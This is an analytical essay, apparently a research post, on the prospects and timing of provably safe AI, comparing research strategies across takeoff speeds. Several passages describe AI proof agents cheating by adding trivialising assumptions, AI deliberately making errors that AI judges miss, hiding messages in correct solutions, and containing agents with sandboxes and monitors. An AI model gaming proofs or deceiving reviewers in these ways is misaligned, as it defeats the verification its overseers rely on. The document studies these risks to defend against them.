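Ammann expects help from AI well short of superintelligence. An assistant for modelling would resemble today's coding assistants. It could suggest parts of a model, point out contradictions and produce counterexamples that show what the experts left out. A commenter under *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* agreed more with Dickson that most of the plan needs AI so good that the plan would be irrelevant by then, but made an exception for software security.

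So far, the evidence from 2026 favours Ammann on software and leaves the rest open. Even with software, where the thing to be modelled is available in full, AI makes serious mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a program that keeps several servers in agreement using a method called Raft. Claude more or less reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Models of this kind written by leading AI systems scored almost 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

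Engineers can find such errors by running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. With a power grid or a cell, each comparison needs a measurement, and nobody can test the dangerous cases at will. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the engineers got good results by treating it as three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the rubber model's error, so the model could not have supported a guarantee.

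Omohundro hopes that AI will soon translate all engineering knowledge into formal rules, starting with handbooks that contain precise equations and tables. In a discussion of Dickson's post, another participant objected that such rules work because the people who use them want their bridges to stand. An AI trying to make a bridge fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule and collapses anyway. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. AI could therefore do the translation very quickly and still leave the harder job of finding rules that hold against someone trying to defeat them.

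### Turning a network's knowledge into code

Tegmark has proposed a way to avoid modelling or controlling the most powerful AI directly. People would use the AI to discover new algorithms, have it write them as ordinary programs with proofs, and deploy only the programs. He compares this to asking an expert who has found a better way to fly a rocket to write the method as software that engineers can verify, instead of putting the expert in the cockpit.

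In Tegmark's tests, reported in November 2025, AI that had to write both a program and its proof from a human-written specification succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A year later, proofs about whole libraries make the coding part of this plan look more realistic.

The plan also needs AI to be able to express its most useful knowledge as code. Tegmark says that cats cannot do this at all and that people can do it with a modest fraction of what they know, and he conjectures that the fraction grows with intelligence. He may be right, but the number of abilities that AI cannot turn into code could still grow. Suppose one AI has 100 useful abilities and can turn 30 into code, while a later one has 1,000 and can turn 600 into code. The share it cannot turn into code falls from 70% to 40%, but the number rises from 70 to 400. Companies would have a strong reason to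 use those 400 by running the network itself, as Hatfield-Dodds predicted they would for tasks that suit machine learning.

Extracted code is easier to examine than a neural network, but it doesn't remove the need for a world model. A verified program for flying a rocket is safe only if the equations in its specification describe the rocket and the air around it.

### Why a fast takeoff brings labour but little time

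A fast takeoff supplies a lot of AI labour but little time to use it. If a three-month takeoff provides a million AI researchers and a five-year takeoff provides 50,000, each supplies 250,000 researcher-years of work. In the table above, though, physical testing and adoption take 14 months even with AI's help, which fits easily into the five-year takeoff. To finish during the three-month one, they would have to begin about a year before the million researchers arrived, when most of the proofs might not exist.

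Some tests take the same amount of time however many researchers work on them. An operator may want to see how a new grid controller performs through a real winter before relying on it. A computer can simulate a thousand winters in a day, but the simulation uses the world model, which the test is partly meant to check.

Very capable AI might speed up physical work too, by running factories and robots that replace old equipment in weeks. People would then be relying on AI to rebuild their infrastructure before any guarantee covered that AI, which the programme is meant to prevent.

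A slow takeoff, by contrast, leaves time for testing and adoption, but AI remains a weaker prover and modeller for longer, and dangerous systems may already be in use. The best scenario for the programme is uneven progress, in which AI gets very good at proofs and models well before it can do serious harm. Software verification in 2026 fits the first half of that description. But the same skills help attackers find flaws, so the ability to do serious harm may not come much later.

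How people react could also depend on the speed of takeoff. Omohundro suspects that people will make the large changes only after AI has caused disasters, and wants detailed plans to be ready by then. A slow takeoff could leave years between the first disaster and the arrival of AI that no one can control, but in a fast one, a government might still be debating the first disaster when that AI arrives.

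### Trusting AI with the specification

Omohundro wants to use untrusted AI, even on untrusted computers in untrusted countries, to build systems that people can trust. The AI would have to supply a proof that each design meets its specification. This protects people only if somebody else chooses the specification, because an AI that writes both the specification and the proof can prove something true but useless.

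An AI that writes proofs can cheat without having bad intentions. In *Vero*, the graders rejected 14% of the best agent's remaining failures as cheating, such as an attempt to add an assumption that made the proof trivial. They could do so because the specifications were fixed and the rules for proofs were clear. But the specifications themselves contained errors. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

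Having a second AI review the specifications helps only partly. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 specifications and gets 778 right, the best rate in their study. The judge would miss about 58 of the 222 faulty ones, and another judge with the same blind spots would miss the same 58. An AI trying to deceive its users could also deliberately make the kinds of mistakes that judges tend to miss.

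Ammann opposes fully automating world modelling because it would expose people to an AI's mistakes or deliberate scheming. Ammann wants human experts to write the models with help from narrow AI systems, and wants the models to remain open to human audit. To stop an AI from hiding a dangerous message in a correct solution, Ammann suggests making it prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which leaves it one bit of information to control. That may work for a well-defined puzzle, but there are many reasonable ways to specify a safe power grid, so an AI that drafts the specification has much more freedom.

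An untrusted AI is safer as a critic of specifications than as their author. Suppose engineers write a specification that keeps every power line within its limit, and an AI points out that the specification still allows the grid to cut off a hospital. The engineers can confirm this themselves, whatever the AI's motives, and add a rule about hospitals. The AI may not have reported every such gap, but the engineers are better off than before, and they can ask other AI systems to look as well.

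Keeping people in charge of the specifications takes time. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, one expert would need 260 hours to read them, or six and a half working weeks. A world model of a million lines would take 10,000 hours, and although a team could share the reading, somebody would have to understand how the parts fit together. If careful review meant that AI made specification and modelling only twice as fast, instead of five times as fast, the programme in the table would take 28.5 months instead of 21 and would no longer fit into a two-year window.

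## Dividing effort between early results and completion

Funders and research teams have to choose projects before they know how much time they have, and they will find out too late to change their choices. Much of the thinking on this dates from about 2014, when the median expert in a survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The reasoning still applies if only a few years remain.

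### Which work to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when work against the gravest risks to humanity does the most good. Ord's main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder its form is to predict, so people who start early may choose the wrong remedy or do work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

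Other work is more useful when done early. The sooner a field corrects its course, the less effort it wastes, and people who train earlier can use their skills for more of their careers. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some projects also have serial depth: each stage must finish before the next begins, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

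For provable safety, this favours starting with specialist training, proof tools and decisions about which systems most need a guarantee. Many proofs about particular programs can wait, since AI is reducing the work they take. Serial depth is probably a stronger reason to start early here than Ord's examples suggest. However many people it employs, a water company has to test a controller before certifying it, and certify it before installing it.

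*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also accounts for uncertainty about when a risk will arrive. Many people will be able to work on a risk that arrives late, but "only we are in a position to mitigate early risks". If extra work has diminishing returns, each hour does more good on a risk that fewer people will ever work on.

To estimate the size of this effect, Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years) with AI that arrives "later" (in 20 to 70 years). The value of an extra hour of work on the "soon" case, relative to the "later" case, is the product of three ratios. The figures are median guesses by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

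- Probability: AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later.
- Relevance: work done today would be 1.5 times as well suited to AI that arrives soon.
- Crowding: AI safety would receive 10 times as much work in total if AI arrived later.

The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so work aimed at the less likely case was about three times as valuable. Crowding has such a large effect because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If it could take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each extra year helps about ten times as much in the smaller field.

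Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger. The ratio is then about 1.5 to 1 in favor of later AI. The guesses varied so much that the first model's ratio ranges from about 0.1, using everyone's lowest figures, to about 150, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that both cases deserved attention and that people were perhaps neglecting the early one.

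This reasoning supports work on early results more than work on the full programme. Diminishing returns are a fair assumption when a problem might turn out to be easy, but some steps take a known minimum time. If testing and installation take 14 months, adding a researcher cannot help finish the full programme within a 12-month window. Any extra effort justified by the possibility of a short window should therefore go to projects that could be in use before it closes.

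### Why long windows also deserve weight

People can often achieve more if they have longer before AI research is automated. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines "leverage" as the expected impact of an effort if a given world turns out to be the real one. The effective altruism community, which provides much AI safety funding, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Researchers would also understand the problem better, and governments would have had more time to prepare.

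The note estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, largely because a later date lowers the risk that a few people seize extreme power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have to reduce it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately could do this, but expects funders to have more effect in the 2035 world, where there is time to build organisations that can use large sums. These estimates are rough and subjective. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney divides the work similarly, matching governance inside AI companies to very short timelines and community-building to longer ones.

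In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. A project that needs five years therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to finish in time. If a project has a chance q of finishing too late, it must be worth 1/(1 − q) times as much, if finished in time, to match a project that gives results at once. That is 1.25 times for a 20% chance, 2 times for 50% and 5 times for 80%. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord thinks a loss of 20% or even 50% is easily outweighed if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

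The forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would apply a much larger discount. A five-year project to model the electricity grid could make sense on Ord's dates but not on theirs. Even Ord accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

Ord advises individuals to specialise while the community as a whole covers every plausible window. A commenter on the essay still thought most people should focus on short windows, partly because work aimed at a short window usually remains useful in a long one, while work aimed at a long window is less often useful in a short one. A verified sandbox would remain useful in this way, since it could contain AI agents in 2027 and in 2037, but this is less true of a proof about machine code for one processor, which engineers may have to redo within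 a few years.

### Building now or preparing for better AI

A user can stop an "anytime" algorithm at any moment and still get the best answer found so far. Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants the research portfolio to work the same way, with provable safety as one method among others.

The idea has support outside the field. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that developers need an anytime approach because short timelines are plausible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that, in the short term, researchers fine-tune an existing frontier model to estimate how badly a user's request could turn out, and use it as a guardrail. In the long term, they would build a new kind of AI with much stronger guarantees. The plan includes the guardrail because weaker assurances "could be all we can muster" before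 uncontrolled AI becomes a danger.

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro instead recommended preparing for powerful future AI tools over making large efforts to build with the tools then available. They wrote that a team might spend a year designing and testing a system that lets AI safely control an industrial process, and that two years later an AI could produce a verified version from a specification in an afternoon. They wanted people to write specifications, translate between proof languages and plan for the demand that would follow the first AI-caused disaster. They also suggested building a few small demonstrations, such as a provably secure camera system, that governments could adopt after such a disaster.

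An invented example shows when each approach does better. A team can either build one verified system a year by hand or write one specification a month. After two years, an AI becomes available that can build a system from a specification immediately. The table gives the number of finished systems at the end of the window.

| Plan | Window of 18 months | Window of 30 months | 30 months, but the AI arrives too late |
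|---|---|---|---|
| Build by hand until the AI arrives | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Write specifications until the AI arrives | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Build for a year, then write specifications | 1 | 19 | 1 |

Preparing is much better if the window stays open for a while after the AI arrives, and useless if it doesn't. The mixed plan, a form of anytime portfolio, produces 11 fewer systems in the good case but still produces one in each of the other cases.

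Installation time changes the comparison. If each system takes a year to install, only those finished by month 18 are in use by month 30. In that case, building by hand gives one working system by month 30, and writing specifications gives none. Goldhaber and Omohundro's advice is therefore best for software that a company can update overnight and worst for equipment that takes years to replace.

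In software, events since 2024 have supported the argument for waiting for better AI. A team that had spent two years verifying a library by hand would have watched AI agents do comparable work in weeks. But next year's AI will probably be better still, so the same argument applies every year, and people who always accept it will never build anything. Waiting also leaves plans untested. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) criticises researchers who hope to "swerve towards safety at the end", and warns that policymakers in a crisis will need "time-tested solutions", not untested blueprints. The first attempt to build something from a specification may expose its mistakes.

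ARIA's eight-week cycles are a compromise. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that short cycles let teams adjust their ambitions to what the latest AI can do, so they can finish something without committing two years to tools that will soon be obsolete. But Ammann expects other people to build the programme's most consequential applications after it ends. The verified software might be useful if time is short, but most of the hoped-for benefit will take longer.

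### Building blocks and detours

An early result is a building block if it reduces the work left in the full programme, and a detour if it leaves that work unchanged. Most results are somewhere in between. If a team spends a year on something that saves six months later, it delays completion by six months. If it spends a year on a tool that saves two years, the tool is worth making even if nobody uses it before completion.

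Work that produces early results but doesn't advance the full programme can still be worth doing, because it may protect people in the meantime. Distinguishing it from work that does both matters most to someone who wants early results without sacrificing the full programme.

A proof checker is a building block that every guarantee needs. It will become more important if AI produces proofs that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, to prove that a water tank can never overflow, an AI could look for a quantity, calculated from the state of the tank and its pumps, that is zero or less when the system starts, is above zero whenever the tank overflows, and never increases from one step to the next. If such a quantity exists, the tank can't overflow. Finding one may take a neural network and a great deal of computing power, but the checker only has to confirm those three conditions.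 Ammann hopes that certificates of this kind will make guarantees possible for systems too complicated for ordinary proofs. Because Lean and Rocq already exist, a new checker adds only what they lack, such as the ability to serve many AI agents at once. It provides almost no protection until somebody supplies a proof.

Building a verified firewall would mostly not advance the full programme. According to ARIA, Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 for demonstrating its tools was a firewall that secures connections across the open internet. It could protect a power station as soon as an engineer installed it. The full programme would need secure connections too, because a gatekeeper is no use if an attacker can send commands that bypass it. But most of the programme's remaining work is modelling the world and specifying harm, and a firewall's rules about network messages contribute very little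 to either.

Many details of a power grid model, such as the capacity of each line, are no help in modelling a hospital and go out of date when the operator adds a wind farm. The methods used to build the model are more reusable. A grid combines continuous physics, switches that are either on or off, and uncertain weather, and Ammann's programme aims for a common mathematical language for systems that mix all of these. A team that develops this language while modelling a grid contributes more to the full programme than one that writes a model for a single operator. If there is little time before advanced AI arrives, a grid model protects nobody unless a specification, a verifier and a willing operator are also ready.

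Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a library of safety specifications that engineers could combine and reuse. General specifications, such as a definition of what it means for a controller to fail safely, would help complete the larger research program, while a rule for one factory's boiler would mostly divert effort from it. The library does nothing by itself, but it becomes much more valuable once AI can quickly build software that meets the specifications. However, one wrong definition could end up in every system that uses the library.

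The best early projects are useful immediately and also reduce the remaining work. A verified sandbox is a good candidate because it can restrict today's AI agents, and the full programme will need something like it to ensure that an AI acts only through the gatekeeper.

### How early results can do harm

People may trust a partial guarantee too much. Imagine a company that faces ten attacks a year over the internet and ten by other routes, such as infected laptops. Its security staff stop half of each, so ten succeed. The company then installs a verified firewall that blocks nine of the ten internet attacks. If it keeps its staff, they stop half of the remaining eleven, and five or six succeed. If it dismisses them because it trusts the firewall, all eleven succeed, one more than before the firewall was installed.

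The usual response is to publish what the guarantee leaves out. Ammann's cybersecurity teams must state their assumptions and the attackers they considered, and a separate team tries to break each system. This should work well for specialists who read the documents. A manager who sees only the word "verified" in a sales brochure may still cut the budget for other protections that are needed, so regulators and insurers would have to require that those protections stay in place.

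Work on early results can also take people away from completing the full programme. Supporters can reply that many of these people would never have worked on it. An engineer who verifies cryptography at Microsoft, for example, would probably not have modelled a pandemic instead. Early successes may also attract money and recruits. Ord generally preferred to leave specific research until later, but accepted that some early research helps with fundraising and academic credibility, and that a movement is hard to maintain if everything stays abstract. The supporters' reply is weakest for the few people who can judge whether a specification captures what matters, because every early project and the full programme still need them even as AI takes over the proofs.

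The third danger is that proof tools speed up AI. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source and hopes that AI companies will use them as training tasks. A model that writes ordinary code can sometimes pass tests by cheating, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win" because models trained this way would make better use of the tools.

But better proof tools could also shorten the time before dangerous AI arrives. Wiblin reports that Ord attributes AI's recent leaps in mathematics and coding to tasks with checkable answers, which let a model try repeatedly and learn from what works. Proof tools supply more of these tasks. If they bring completion forward by six months but dangerous AI forward by eight, the full programme ends up two months worse off. Researchers using other methods lose eight months and may not benefit from the tools.

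Supporters could answer that AI companies already have plenty of checkable tasks and can generate more, so ARIA's tools would make little difference to general progress. This is plausible, but if the companies would have trained their models on proofs anyway, ARIA also adds little to the models' skill at proving, which weakens the claimed benefit. A better answer is that practice at proofs may improve proving more than it improves the abilities that make AI dangerous. Nobody has measured this, and recent models that are good at both proofs and finding security flaws give reason for doubt.

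*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety research and other uses. It finds that committing to a constant rule loses little, provided that safety work does not also advance AI's capabilities. Proof tools may advance them, which is a reason for funders to review support for these tools regularly rather than commit firmly to a plan.

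### Comparing provable safety with other safety research

A project that has some value in every window can still be a worse use of money than the alternatives. The table compares two invented projects that cost the same, showing by how many percentage points each would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

| Project | Short window | Long window | Average if a short window has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
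| Provable safety | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Another safety method | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The provable-safety project has some value whether the window is short or long, and it is the better choice if a long window is more likely. If the chance of a short window is 60%, the other project is better.

Filling in such a table with real numbers would require estimating how much protection each method provides per pound or per researcher. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, argues that nobody knows this even for safety research as a whole. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. At Gan's fitted productivity, each halving of the danger takes 2.9 months even if all of the company's computing power goes to safety research. Meeting the model's strict limit on danger takes about six halvings, or at least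 17.2 months. If safety research is much less productive than that, extra time adds little protection. Comparing provable safety with research on monitoring AI, for example, would require a separate productivity figure for each, and neither figure exists.

The comparison would also have to count only what extra money adds. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found just two company papers on making AI safe by design, the category that includes provable safety, but it noted that ARIA's £59 million would bring the area a lot of attention anyway. Since then, large companies have begun paying for verified software. Extra money now probably adds more in specifications and physical models, which have fewer commercial funders, although those are also the parts least likely to be ready in a short window.

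The value of each safety method depends on which others are in use. A verified sandbox is worth more if somebody monitors the channels it leaves open, and the monitoring is worth more if the sandbox stops an AI from getting around it. A funder who ranks the two separately and pays only for the higher-ranked one could therefore end up with less protection than one who splits the money.
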